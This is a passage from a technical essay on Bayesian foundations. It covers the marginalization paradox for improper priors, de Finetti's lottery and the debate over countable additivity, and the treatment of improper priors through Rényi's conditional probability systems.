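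This makes the theorem empty for the change-point example, but not false. Jaynes's own exercises also count against his explanation. In one case, he gives a third Bayesian, B₃, the same prior information about η as B₁ but only the ratios as data, and asks the reader to prove that B₃ always agrees with B₂. So prior information about η makes no difference to someone who has only the ratios, at least when η has a proper prior that does not depend on ζ. B₁'s advantage comes from combining that information with the lengths.

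If η has an exponential prior with density b · exp(−bη), for example, B₁'s posterior is proportional to 1/(c^ζ · (b + S)ⁿ⁺¹) and depends on the length of the first interval compared with b. The ratios in the table are fixed at 4 : 6 : 1.

| First interval divided by b | Probability of a smaller value, given the ratios | B₁'s probability that ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
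| 10 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

Averaged over all possible lengths, B₁'s probability is 0.279, the same as B₂'s, and knowing the length moves it up or down. Under the flat prior, however, B₁'s probability is 0.364 whatever the length. Extra information cannot explain this shift, because the shift is the same for every length.

As b goes to 0, the exponential prior becomes flat. If the first interval stays at 4 days, its ratio to b grows without bound and B₁'s probability approaches 0.364. But the prior also predicts shorter intervals as b shrinks, and the probabilities in the middle column stay the same. The flat prior's posterior is therefore a pointwise limit but not an average limit.

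Stone, Dawid and Zidek make this argument for the 1972 example, which has two exponential observations and an unknown ratio between their rates. They also show that gamma priors approaching 1/η do lead to B₂'s posterior on average. Lindqvist and Taraldsen illustrate the problem with a uniform prior on the rate up to 500. The posterior is indistinguishable from the one under the flat prior when the first observation is 1, but clearly different when it is 0.001.

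### The rejoinder and an offer to bet

Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1996), in *Critique of E. T. Jaynes's "Paradoxes of Probability Theory"*, defended the reduction principle, which holds that if a method of inference gives an answer that depends only on z, then applying the method to z alone should give the same answer. Wallstrom accepts the principle but denies that it applies. With an improper prior on η, the distribution of y and z given ζ has an infinite total, so nobody has shown that B₁'s formal posterior answers a real problem of inference. Wallstrom credits Jaynes with tracing the trouble to careless handling of infinities, but finds his appeal to different prior information not entirely successful.

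The three statisticians later regretted the word "paradox", because it suggests that the two answers can be reconciled on closer inspection. They prefer "inconsistency", and they offered to bet against anyone who sided with B₁. In the bet on the 1972 example, a computer would draw the unknown ratio of rates from an agreed prior and simulate the observed ratio, and B₁'s posterior would set the odds.

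To apply the same test to the machine, suppose a computer draws ζ with equal probabilities and then simulates the intervals, using any rate η. Among the cases with ratios very close to 4 : 6 : 1, about 27.9 per cent have ζ = 3. In these cases, B₁ would pay 36.4 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if ζ = 3, and would lose 8.5 cents on average, whatever η is.

The 1973 paper helped turn many statisticians against improper priors. In the same year, according to *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures* (2011), Dennis Lindley concluded that the rules of probability require every prior to be proper. Jaynes thought Lindley had given in too easily.

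Yet both sides agree that infinite quantities must be justified as limits. Jaynes says that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a definite sequence of proper priors. Dawid and colleagues say that infinity is useful in practice only as "an idealized approximation of the finite". Wallstrom (2007) argues that the whole dispute depends on the type of limit, because Jaynes uses pointwise limits and Stone uses average limits.

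### Why average limits avoid the conflict

Wallstrom resolves the paradox by accepting an improper inference only if it is an average limit of posteriors from proper priors. Marginalization preserves such limits. If the posteriors from a sequence of proper priors approach a posterior F on average, and F's probabilities for ζ depend only on z, then the same priors' posteriors for ζ given z alone also approach those probabilities on average.

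- For each proper prior, the probabilities of ζ given z are averages over y of its probabilities given y and z.
- The distance between these averages and F's probabilities is at most the average of the distances for the separate values of y.
- Averaging over z as well shows that the error after discarding y is no larger than the error before. It therefore also goes to 0.

Someone who discards y thus reaches the same limit as someone who keeps it, but formal posteriors need not agree in this way. In the machine example, B₁ gives a probability of 0.919 to ζ being 2 or 3, and B₂ gives it 0.819. For any proper prior on η that does not depend on ζ, the correct posterior probabilities given these ratios must average to 0.819, so B₁'s average error is at least 0.10, however close to flat the prior is.

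Bayes' theorem can still fail for an average limit when applied formally to the reduced data. In Stone and Dawid's example, the measurements are normal with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the quantity of interest is μ/σ. As *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors* explains, Jeffreys's prior density 1/σ gives a posterior for μ/σ that depends on the data only through a single statistic, r, whose distribution depends only on μ/σ. But no prior on μ/σ, combined with the likelihood of r, gives that posterior.

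The posterior for μ and σ is nevertheless an average limit, by Stone's theorem on amenable groups, and so is the posterior for μ/σ derived from it. There is no contradiction, because an average limit has to satisfy Bayes' theorem only approximately, and only for data that are probable under the proper priors. Those priors must spread μ over a range very wide compared with σ, so most of these data come from values of μ/σ far from 0. The result therefore offers little reassurance to an analyst who expects μ/σ to be around 1.

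### Whether ignorance has a unique prior

Jaynes saw the paradox as supporting objective priors. If B₁ and B₂ agree, adding η to the problem with that prior has not changed the conclusions about ζ. Jaynes inferred that the prior carries no information about η, and he proposed defining complete ignorance by such agreement. For a parameter that, like η, only sets the scale of the data, this definition selects the density 1/η. Symmetry and average limits select the same density, so the case for it does not rest on the marginalization argument alone.

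For μ/σ, the definition gives 1/σ² as the prior density of μ and σ, because B₁ and B₂ agree under that prior. But the usual ignorance prior for these parameters is 1/σ. Jaynes missed this conflict because he believed that B₁ and B₂ disagreed in this example under every prior, proper or improper. However, 1/σ² reconciles them, and no proper prior can produce the disagreement. An analyst who wants to estimate both μ and μ/σ would thus need two priors for one state of ignorance. Average limits favour 1/σ, so they don't support switching to 1/σ².

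It is also unclear which prior an improper joint prior places on the quantity of interest. In the lecture notes' example, two positive quantities have a constant joint density, which looks like a flat prior on each. Replacing the second quantity with its ratio to the first makes the joint density proportional to the first quantity. Factoring this density gives the first quantity an increasing density instead of a flat one, although the joint prior is the same.

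Average limits may not help in multivariate problems. Wallstrom concludes that they appear not to exist for the ignorance priors corresponding to the group of all invertible matrices, because that group is not amenable. In his view, average limits make the objective approach of Jeffreys and Jaynes workable in only a very limited range of problems with improper priors, although that range includes the common ones with an unknown location or scale.

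Many objective Bayesians now let the prior depend on the quantity they want to estimate, instead of assigning a single prior to each state of information. They can then use 1/σ for μ and 1/σ² for μ/σ, but their choice of prior reflects the question as well as what they know. José Bernardo and Adrian Smith go further. In a discussion of repeated trials with an unknown chance of success, quoted in *On Bayes' theorem for improper mixtures*, they call the improper limit "merely an approximation device" and deny that it has any special status in representing ignorance.

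## The dispute over countable additivity

De Finetti took probabilities to be degrees of belief, and he thought a person could be equally confident in each of infinitely many lottery tickets. A uniform probability on the positive integers could therefore be someone's real opinion. On this view, a finitely additive limit of the distributions Pₙ counts as a probability, unless rational belief has to be countably additive, in which case the limit may still be useful in calculations but is not a probability.

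### De Finetti's lottery

His case has three premises:

1. A fair lottery with one ticket for each positive integer is conceivable. Exactly one ticket wins, and nobody knows anything that favours one ticket over another.
2. Someone who considers the lottery fair may give every ticket the same probability.
3. Countable additivity forbids this, because under any countably additive distribution some finite set of tickets {1, …, M} has a probability above 99 per cent.

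Under countable additivity, there must be some number M, however large, such that the infinitely many tickets above M have less than a 1 per cent chance between them. Nothing in the description of the lottery supports this, even if M is 10¹⁰⁰. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, quotes de Finetti's surprise that a purely formal axiom could impose such a judgement. De Finetti therefore rejected countable additivity as a general rule and assigned every ticket probability 0.

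Critics of the first premise object that no physical process could draw an integer fairly, since any real process favours the front of the sequence. The philosopher Jon Williamson replied in 1999 that this objection concerns physical chance, not belief. Bartha illustrates the difference with two coins that look alike, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other tails 90 per cent of the time. Someone who picks one at random should give heads a probability of ½, despite knowing that the coin is biased. Similarly, for every process that favours ticket 5 over ticket 500, there is another that favours 500 over 5 by the same amount. But giving the two processes equal weight relies on the same kind of symmetry the critics reject, so Bartha considers this argument a stalemate.

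De Finetti's own probabilities also imply strong opinions about the size of the winning number. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, points out that the winning ticket exceeds any given number with probability 1. A countably additive believer, by contrast, is nearly sure that the winner lies below some particular number. Howson sees no reason to regret ruling out de Finetti's lottery, and denies that fairness should decide whether countable additivity holds.

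### Betting on every ticket at once

Williamson defended countable additivity with a Dutch book of infinitely many bets. Suppose an agent considers pₙ dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if n wins.

- A buyer buys one such ticket from the agent for every n.
- The agent takes in p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … dollars.
- Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays out one dollar.
- If the prices add up to less than 1, the agent loses the difference, whichever ticket wins.

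In de Finetti's lottery every price is 0, so the agent gives away all the tickets and loses a full dollar.

De Finetti knew about this loss. He replied that a Dutch book reveals a fault only if a package of fair bets is itself fair. Howson explains that de Finetti considered this assumption a good approximation for small stakes, but not strictly true, because people dislike risk. The arguments for the finite rules of probability rely on packages of at most three bets. The argument for countable additivity relies on an infinite package, and de Finetti thought that assuming its fairness begged the question. He therefore required only that no finite set of bets should guarantee a loss. Someone who gives away the first million tickets meets this requirement, because some other ticket may win.

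Howson (2008), in *De Finetti, Countable Additivity, Consistency and Coherence*, defended this position by comparing probability with deductive logic. On his reading, countable additivity conflicted with de Finetti's intuitions about which rules are rules of consistency.

Another objection is that an agent need not give a ticket away, since doing so can only lose money. Easwaran, in *Why Countable Additivity?*, answers this by following the philosopher Brian Skyrms and assuming only that the agent accepts bets at strictly favourable prices. The buyer can then pay 1/3 of a dollar for ticket 1, 1/9 for ticket 2, 1/27 for ticket 3, and so on. Each price is better than the agent's fair price of 0, but the prices total only 50 cents, so the agent still loses 50 cents after paying $1 on the winning ticket.

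This change also answers the objection that Williamson's argument proves too much. If a point is drawn uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, each point has probability 0, so an agent who accepts exactly fair prices would give away a ticket on every point and lose a dollar, even though the distribution is countably additive. If each ticket must sell for some positive amount, the buyer would have to pay an infinite total, because uncountably many positive numbers have an infinite sum. The revised argument therefore supports countable additivity without ruling out this distribution.

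### A Dutch book against a fair coin

Infinite packages of bets can also guarantee a loss for agents whose probabilities are countably additive. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* describes a series of bets on a fair coin that the philosopher Vann McGee published in 1999. The table shows the agent's gains in pounds from the first four bets and the total from the whole series.

| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total, all bets |
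|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |
| Toss 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the fourth row, bet 5 costs the agent the £80 that bet 4 brings in. Each bet has an expected gain of £1. The first, for example, gains £3 or loses £1 with equal probability. Yet the agent loses £1 on the whole series, however the coin lands. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew concluded that exposure to an infinite Dutch book cannot be a sign of irrationality, since even someone who believes a coin is fair is exposed to one.

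Lopez-Wild replies that McGee's series of bets should not be allowed. The first n bets have an expected gain of n pounds, but the whole series has an expected gain of −1, so the expected gain of the first n bets does not approach that of the whole series as n grows. He proposes to allow an infinite package of bets only if its expected value is the limit of the expected values of its finite parts. He argues that such packages can guarantee a loss for anyone whose probabilities are not countably additive, and for no one else.

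This criterion also excludes Williamson's Dutch book if the agent's own probabilities determine the expected values. In de Finetti's lottery, giving away the first n tickets has an expected loss of 0 for every n, because the probability that one of them wins is 0. Giving away all the tickets loses a dollar, so the expected values again fail to converge to that of the whole package. More generally, any finite package of fair bets has an expected gain of 0, so an infinite package that meets the criterion does too, and it cannot guarantee a loss of any fixed amount, however small. It can still guarantee some loss in de Finetti's lottery, for example if the agent gives away, for every n, a ticket that pays 1/n dollars if n wins. But if every ticket has a positive probability of winning, a package that always loses money has a negative expected gain and fails the criterion, so no package that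 meets the criterion guarantees a loss, even if the agent's probabilities add up to less than 1.

The two cases do differ in the size of the sums. McGee's bets have no upper limit, whereas de Finetti's agent never loses more than a dollar. Lopez-Wild cites a theorem by the statistician David Freedman that uses this difference. If an agent also accepts infinite packages of bets whose running totals stay within a fixed bound, only countably additive probabilities avoid a sure loss.

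The infinite Dutch book therefore depends on the premise that a bounded package of fair bets is fair even when it is infinite. For probabilities, accepting that premise amounts to accepting countable additivity, as de Finetti complained. Someone who rejects it will accept any finite number of these bets but refuse the whole infinite set, even though the set puts no more than a dollar at risk. This is awkward but not contradictory, and nobody can place infinitely many separate bets.

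### Knowing the answer before the evidence

The argument from conglomerability depends less on infinite betting. Schervish and colleagues proved that anyone who gives up countable additivity must accept that conglomerability fails in some countable partition. Their theorem assumes that the collection of events is closed under countable unions. For probabilities that take only finitely many values, it also assumes that every set is an event and that the conditional probabilities are consistent with one another.

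The mathematician Lester Dubins sent de Finetti an example that makes this look like a serious fault. A fair coin decides between two lotteries. In lottery A, every ticket has probability 0, as in de Finetti's lottery. In lottery B, ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ. An agent sees the winning number and has to judge which lottery produced it.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of A after any number n is drawn is 0, because n has probability 0 under A and positive probability under B. The agent initially gives A a probability of ½, knowing that the draw will reduce it to 0 whichever number comes up. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called this "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in a 1996 paper.

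The problem does not arise if A is a uniform draw from the first million integers. The posterior probability of A is 0.00003 if the number drawn is 5, 0.51 if it is 20 and 0.999 if it is 30, so the evidence favours B when the number is small and A when it is large. A larger upper bound raises the number at which the evidence switches to A, and in the limit every number favours B.

According to Howson, de Finetti regarded such results as surprises that seem paradoxical only until one gets used to them. He also noted that the agent can do better than betting on B every time, for example by betting on A whenever the number exceeds 10. This rule is always right under A and fails with probability 1/1,024 under B, so it succeeds with probability 0.9995 overall, compared with ½ for betting on B every time. Raising the cut-off always improves the rule, so no cut-off is best.

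The rule is sound, but it ignores the posterior probabilities, which favour B after every number. An agent who intends to follow those probabilities would pay to avoid information. Suppose a correct guess of A wins three dollars and a correct guess of B wins one. Without seeing the number, the agent guesses A and expects to win $1.50. After seeing any number, the agent would guess B, and before seeing it, the expected winnings from that guess are 50 cents. The agent should therefore be willing to pay up to a dollar not to see the number.

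The agent can also lose money for certain. Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, describe an argument that uses bets the two parties call off unless a stated condition holds. In Dubins's example, the agent pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if A is true. For each n, the agent also agrees to hand the ticket back for nothing if n is the winning number, and so loses 50 cents whichever number wins. Because only one of these infinitely many agreements takes effect, De Finetti can't object that the agent has to settle infinitely many bets, though he can still refuse the whole plan.

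### A weaker rule

In his posthumous 2024 article, Howson no longer accepts de Finetti's lottery. He thinks Dubins's example comes close enough to a contradiction to require a new rule, but that countable additivity is stronger than necessary. He proposes instead that if each of countably many statements has probability 1, then so does the statement that they are all true. He calls this rule C-minus and bases it on the idea that certainty about premises should carry over to whatever follows from them.

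The rule excludes the lottery directly. The statements "1 does not win", "2 does not win" and so on all have probability 1, so under C-minus it would be certain that no ticket wins. It excludes Dubins's example too:

- Given any number n, lottery A has probability 0, so the statement "if n is drawn, the lottery is not A" has probability 1.
- By C-minus, all these statements are true together with probability 1.
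- Some number is certain to be drawn, so the lottery is not A with probability 1. This contradicts the initial probability of ½.

But C-minus does not always prevent foregone conclusions. Let P be an equal mixture of the weights 1/2ⁿ and a uniform probability that agrees with density. Every integer has positive probability under P, so only the set of all integers has probability 1, and P satisfies C-minus trivially. Let E be the set of even numbers from 12 upwards, which has probability just over ¼.

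The integers can be sorted into groups that pair 1 with 12, 3 with 14, 5 with 16, and so on, with the even numbers up to 10 added to the first group. In each group, the odd number is 2,048 times as probable as the member of E. An agent with these probabilities therefore knows in advance that learning the group, whichever it is, will leave E with a probability below 0.0005. If this is as unacceptable as Howson thinks, the only remedy is countable additivity itself, which he left as an open question.

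### Irrational or merely surprising

Defenders of finite additivity reply that countably additive probabilities can violate conglomerability too. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive* shows that this can happen in uncountable partitions under de Finetti and Dubins's theory of conditional probability. Stewart and Nielsen therefore ask why rationality should require conglomerability in all countable partitions but not in uncountable ones. Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability avoids these violations but has its own difficulties, such as the Borel paradox, in which the probability given an event of probability 0 depends on which family of events it is considered part of.

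Easwaran looks for a principle that supports countable additivity and gives a reason to stop there. Under his Comparative Principle, no probability function can assign every member of a partition a higher probability than another probability function does. Dubins's two lotteries violate this principle, because ticket n has probability 1/2ⁿ in lottery B and 0 in lottery A. Every ticket-holder would rather be in lottery B, although each lottery has only one winner.

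The principle excludes every probability that is not countably additive, because one can raise the probability of every member of a countable partition by dividing the missing probability among them. It excludes no countably additive probability, because the members of an uncountable partition cannot all have positive probability. A defender of de Finetti could point out that someone who holds all the tickets above 10 would prefer lottery A, where their probability of winning is 1 instead of 1/1,024. Easwaran thinks this makes the problem for de Finetti worse, since each of those tickets is still more likely to win in lottery B.

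Stewart and Nielsen doubt that the principle will change anyone's mind. They prove that, in a partition whose members all have positive probability, it is equivalent to requiring that an event's probability be the weighted sum of its conditional probabilities. This requirement is stricter than conglomerability, so people who already accept violations of conglomerability have little reason to adopt the principle.

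Violations of conglomerability seem hardest to excuse when the members of the partition are things the agent might learn. Schervish and colleagues show that for some finitely additive probabilities, one can choose conditional probabilities that satisfy conglomerability in any finite number of partitions named in advance. A statistician could then insist on conglomerability for the possible data while tolerating violations in contrived groupings of the integers. But conglomerability for the data is an additional condition, and Dubins's example cannot meet it because Bayes' theorem fixes the conditional probabilities.

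### Learning from repeated observations

Countable additivity also guarantees a form of learning called almost-sure convergence to the truth. Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. By a theorem of Paul Lévy, the agent's posterior probability for any event defined by the sequence approaches 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, except on a set of sequences with probability 0.

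The philosopher Kevin Kelly objected that the guarantee comes partly from the bias de Finetti had noticed. In an example Bartha takes from him, an agent gives probability ½ to the hypothesis that every report in a sequence will be a 1. If the hypothesis is false, the first 0 comes at some position n. A countably additive agent might divide the remaining ½ among the positions by giving position n a probability of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, while an agent who treats the positions like tickets in de Finetti's lottery gives each one probability 0.

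| Reports so far, all 1s | P(all 1s), countably additive | P(all 1s), fair lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 0.5 |

The countably additive agent becomes confident because a late first 0 was unlikely from the start. The other agent expects the first 0, if there is one, to come later than any given position, so no number of 1s counts as evidence for the hypothesis, and the agent never learns it if it is true. Kelly and the philosopher Cory Juhl called countable additivity "a powerful axiom for scientific realism" and asked philosophers to examine it as closely as any other substantive assumption.

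However, learning does not always require countable additivity. In *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (September 2026) constructed a probability that is only finitely additive but whose posteriors converge to the truth almost surely for every event.

A simpler example shows how convergence to the truth can be certain even when the prior is not countably additive. Suppose a sequence contains a single 1 and is otherwise all 0s. With probability ½, de Finetti's lottery determines the position of the 1; otherwise, position n has probability 1/2ⁿ. The prior is not countably additive, since the probabilities of the individual positions sum to only ½, although the 1 must be in one of them. But the 1 is certain to appear eventually, and once it does, the agent knows the whole sequence, so every posterior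 probability is exactly right from then on.

Khan and colleagues' own example gives every finite string of 0s and 1s a positive probability, so convergence requires more care. Their prior has a part that concentrates on sequences with a single 1, and a countably additive part that gives each of those sequences some probability. Replacing the countably additive part with fair coin tosses gives each of those sequences probability 0 under that part. An agent who has seen the single 1 then becomes certain that another will follow, and stays certain however many 0s appear. Sequences with a single 1 together still have positive probability under the prior, so almost-sure convergence fails.

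With countable additivity, almost-sure convergence implies that for any event and any margin of error, there is a number of observations after which the agent's posterior stays within that margin with a probability of at least 99 per cent. No such number exists in the simpler example, because after any fixed number of observations the probability that the 1 has appeared is below ½, and until it appears the agent cannot tell whether the 1 is in an odd or even position.

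Khan and colleagues study an even stronger property, almost-uniform convergence, in which the same small exceptional set of sequences must work for every margin of error. They prove that some probabilities without countable additivity also have this property. They also disprove Nielsen's 2021 theorem that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for it. The conditions are necessary, but their example satisfies both and lacks almost-uniform convergence.

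Someone who gives up countable additivity can still learn, but has to check whether a particular prior allows it, and the prior in Kelly's example does not.

### Bartha's ratios

Bartha takes a middle position. He argues that countable additivity does not apply to de Finetti's lottery but holds for probabilities elsewhere. He agrees that all tickets are equally likely but denies that each has probability 0. Any positive price for a ticket would be too high, but a price of 0 would be too low because the ticket might win. He concludes that a single ticket has no probability and that only comparisons between tickets make sense.

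He expresses these comparisons with relative betting quotients. The quotient of B relative to A is k if, for any stake S, the agent considers it fair to receive kS if A happens and pay S if B happens, doing both if both happen. If A and B have probabilities, and A's is positive, then k is the probability of B divided by that of A. But k can also exist when A and B have no probabilities. For two tickets in the lottery, k is 1 because the agent would exchange a bet on one for an equal bet on the other.

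Quotients for finitely many exclusive events add up, so the quotient between two finite sets of tickets is the ratio of their sizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the lottery in which God offers a choice between tickets 1 to 100 and tickets 101 to 1,000,000. De Finetti assigns probability 0 to both sets. Bartha's quotient is 9,999 in favour of the larger set, which agrees with most people's choice. The even numbers can still have a quotient of ½ relative to the whole lottery, but a single ticket has no quotient relative to the whole, so there are no single-ticket values for countable additivity to sum.

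This avoids Williamson's Dutch book, which needs a price for each ticket, but another infinite package of bets still guarantees the agent a loss. For each ticket m, let the agent accept two exchanges at a quotient of 1. In the first, the agent pays a dollar if m wins and receives a dollar if ticket 2m − 1 wins. The second is the same, except that the agent receives the dollar if ticket 2m wins. Every integer equals 2m − 1 or 2m for exactly one m, so whichever ticket wins, the agent pays two dollars and receives one.

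The agent is certain to lose a dollar, and each ticket affects at most three exchanges, so the sums stay bounded. Bartha's agent must therefore refuse some infinite packages of fair exchanges, and an agent who can refuse them could also keep de Finetti's zero probabilities. The better argument for the quotients is that they distinguish between finite sets of different sizes.

Bartha does not think the lottery justifies dropping countable additivity in general. He sets three conditions for a uniform opinion on a countable partition:

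- There is a good reason to assign no betting price to any single member.
- Any two members are perfectly symmetrical, so that exchanging them changes nothing relevant.
- The symmetries are coherent, which means among other things that they never make an event both as likely as itself and twice as likely.

Kelly's sequence of reports fails the second condition. A first 0 at position 500 requires 499 reports of 1 before it, whereas a first 0 at position 5 requires only four. The reports might also come from independent trials, in which case an early first 0 is more likely than a late one. The agent may still choose a uniform opinion, but cannot defend it by symmetry.

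### What follows for a flat prior

For de Finetti, the analyst in the factory may consider all values of N equally likely. But this opinion is a finitely additive probability and does not determine the flat prior's weights. It also gives each possible serial number probability 0, so coherence hardly restricts what the analyst concludes after seeing one. The formal posterior is therefore one of many permissible answers. An analyst who wants more than coherence also has to check that the posteriors satisfy conglomerability over the possible data.

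In Williamson's view, no rational opinion about N is uniform, and the flat prior can only stand in for a proper one. The analyst should be able to name an upper limit that N almost certainly does not exceed. A rough limit is enough when there are two serial numbers, the larger being 60. With only one serial number, the choice of limit matters a great deal, and the analyst has to defend a particular prior.

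Howson's C-minus also excludes a uniform opinion about N, but it permits the equal mixture of the weights 1/2ⁿ and a uniform probability. This mixture offers little to someone who wants a flat prior, because any particular serial numbers have probability 0 under its uniform half. Bayes' theorem therefore removes that half, and the posterior is the same as if the analyst had used the weights 1/2ⁿ alone.

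Bartha's quotients fit the flat prior most closely, because they assign ratios to finite sets without requiring a finite total. To get a posterior from them, the analyst must also assign a quotient to the data as a whole relative to the data together with N = 60. Bartha argues that if this quotient exists, it must equal the sum of the quotients for the separate values of N. Dividing by that sum gives the formal posterior, but his argument for the equality again uses an infinite Dutch book.

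However, his conditions make the flat prior hard to defend in the factory case. If N is 500, the factory has made everything it would have made if N were 5, plus 495 more items, so the two hypotheses are no more symmetrical than an early and a late first 0. They would be symmetrical if the integers were only labels, as on lottery tickets. Where the ratios are justified, they are also conditional probabilities. For example, given that N is either 60 or 61, equal weights give each value a probability of ½.

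## Improper priors as systems of conditional probabilities

In 1955 the Hungarian mathematician Alfred Rényi proposed a theory that starts from conditional probabilities. One example is the probability of each integer given a finite set of integers, when all integers have equal weight. Every probability in the theory is the probability of an event given a condition, and the set of all possibilities need not be one of the conditions.

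### Rényi's axioms

Rényi gave a simpler version of the theory in a 1970 book, which Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2016), in *Conditional probability and improper priors*, restate. Some sets count as conditions, and each condition B has its own distribution P(· | B). The axioms are:

1. For every condition B, P(· | B) is an ordinary, countably additive probability distribution.
2. The empty set is not a condition, the union of two conditions is a condition, and some countable list of conditions covers all the possibilities.
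3. If B and C are conditions and C contains B, then P(B | C) is positive and P(A | B) = P(A ∩ B | C) / P(B | C).

The third axiom requires the distributions to agree with one another, so narrowing the condition from C to B must give the distribution already assigned to B.

Rényi proved that every such system comes from a measure μ through the formula

P(A | B) = μ(A ∩ B) / μ(B),

and that μ is unique up to a constant factor. Every set B with finite, positive weight can then serve as a condition. The 1955 axioms were more general and also allowed systems that no single measure generates.

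On the positive integers, let the conditions be the sets {1, …, n}, each with its uniform distribution Pₙ. The third axiom holds because conditioning Pₙ on {1, …, m}, where m ≤ n, gives each integer in that set probability (1/n)/(m/n) = 1/m. To find the measure, assign {1} weight 1. Under Pₙ, the set {1, …, n} is n times as probable as {1}, so it has weight n. Each integer therefore has weight 1, and the measure is the flat prior.

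This derivation uses no limit. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist, 2018) makes the same point about the real line, identifying the uniform law with the collection of uniform distributions on the intervals from −n to n. The third axiom also excludes sequences like the one formed by altering Pₙ below √n with the weights 1/k. In that sequence, 1 and 2 are equally probable when n = 2, but 1 is twice as probable as 2 when n = 4, so the distributions are inconsistent with each other.

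The full system contains the uniform distribution on every finite, non-empty set of positive integers. The probability that N is even is 4/9 given {1, …, 9} and 3/4 given {2, 4, 6, 7}. This probability is undefined without a finite condition, because the set of all positive integers has infinite weight. Given a set of n² even numbers and n odd ones, N is still very likely to be even when n is large, but this no longer conflicts with the probability of ½ given {1, …, 1,000}, because the conditions differ.

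In 2007, Taraldsen and Lindqvist suggested interpreting the weights as relative degrees of belief, which is close to Bartha's view of the lottery. They found that the weights cannot be interpreted directly as frequencies, because one cannot make a sequence of independent draws from a distribution with an infinite total.

### Data and parameter in one measure

Taraldsen and Lindqvist (2010), in *Improper Priors Are Not Improper*, build statistics on this basis. They keep Kolmogorov's axioms except the one that sets the total to 1, and they treat the data and the parameter as functions on a single underlying space. With two serial numbers, the larger being m, the joint weight of N and m is the likelihood times the flat prior's weight of 1:

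2(m − 1)/(N(N − 1)), for m from 2 to N.

Summing these weights over m gives 1 for every N, which is the prior. Summing them over N gives 2 for every m, so the measure on the data is also flat. The event m = 60 has weight 2, so we can condition on it. The part of this event with N at most 120 has weight 2 − 2 · 59/120, and dividing by 2 gives 0.508, as in the formal posterior. In this framework, the normalising recipe is an application of the definition of conditional probability.

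With a single serial number m, the joint weight is 1/N. The event m = 60 then has infinite weight, so we cannot condition on it. In general, Taraldsen and Lindqvist require that countably many sets of data, each with finite weight, cover all possible data. For discrete data, this means every possible observation must have finite weight. The posterior then has total probability 1.

This condition is stricter than necessary. Under Haldane's prior, ten failures in ten trials have infinite weight, so the number of successes does not satisfy it. But three successes have finite weight, and Rényi's formula applies to that event directly.

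If the prior has an infinite total, so does the unconditional distribution of every other quantity in the model, even one with only two values. Taraldsen and Lindqvist illustrate this with an example by Gelfand and Sahu. Let X be 1 or 2, let Y be any positive integer, and give each pair (X, Y) the weight 1. The probability that X = 1 appears to be ½. But if we group the pairs so that group v contains (1, v), (2, 2v − 1) and (2, 2v), one of the three pairs in each group has X = 1, so the probability appears to be 1/3.

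In their theory, the event X = 1 has infinite weight and no overall probability. It has probability ½ given any value of Y and 1/3 given any group, which they do not consider a paradox. They explain the marginalization paradox similarly. No set of ratios between the machine's intervals has a finite, positive weight, so one cannot condition on the ratios alone.

Dennis Lindley based his 1965 textbook on Rényi's ideas but rejected improper priors in 1973. Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist (2017) argue in *Improper posteriors are not improper* that his first intuition was right.

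Other axioms are possible, however. Suppose every pair of positive integers has weight 1. Taraldsen and Lindqvist add up the weights, so each value of the second integer has infinite weight and the first integer has no conditional distribution given the second. The statistician John Hartigan instead let the analyst specify the joint, marginal and conditional distributions separately, provided that the product of the marginal and conditional weights is the joint weight. The analyst can then give each value of the second integer weight 1. Each value of the first integer then has conditional weight 1, so the conditional distribution has an infinite total, which Hartigan's theory allows.

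### Posteriors with an infinite total

Taraldsen, Tufto and Lindqvist later dropped the requirement that the data have finite weight. They argue that if an infinite measure can represent uncertainty before the data are observed, it can also do so afterwards. They prove that every observation then determines a posterior measure, unique up to a constant factor, although its total mass may be infinite.

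For a single serial number of 60, the posterior gives each N from 60 upwards the weight 1/N. It determines conditional probabilities given any set of values of N whose total weight is finite. For example, N = 60 is twice as probable as N = 120, and given that N is at most 1,000, the probability that it is at most 120 is 0.250, the same as with the truncated prior.

Without a ceiling, the posterior can give neither that probability nor a median for N. The dependence on the ceiling, which looked like instability before, arises here because each ceiling's figure is the correct answer to a different question. An analyst who wants to know N still has to decide which question to ask.

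Such a posterior can also serve as the prior for more data. A second serial number below 60 has likelihood 1/(N − 1), since it could be any of the N − 1 remaining items. The weights become 1/(N(N − 1)), which have a finite total and match the result of using both numbers at once. Taraldsen and colleagues therefore regard an infinite total as a sign that the analyst may need more data, not that the prior was wrong.

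Their own example is a process such as a machine's breakdowns, with an unknown rate λ and prior density 1/λ. If the machine runs for ten days without a breakdown, the posterior density is exp(−10λ)/λ, which still has infinite weight near 0. Given a rate between 0.01 and 1 per day, the probability that it exceeds 0.1 falls from ½ before the data to 0.12 afterwards. Rates above 0.01 had infinite weight under the prior but have finite weight under the posterior, so this probability can now be computed without an upper bound. It still requires a lower bound and depends on its value. If the lower bound is one millionth per day instead of 0.01, the probability of a rate above 0.1 is 0.02.

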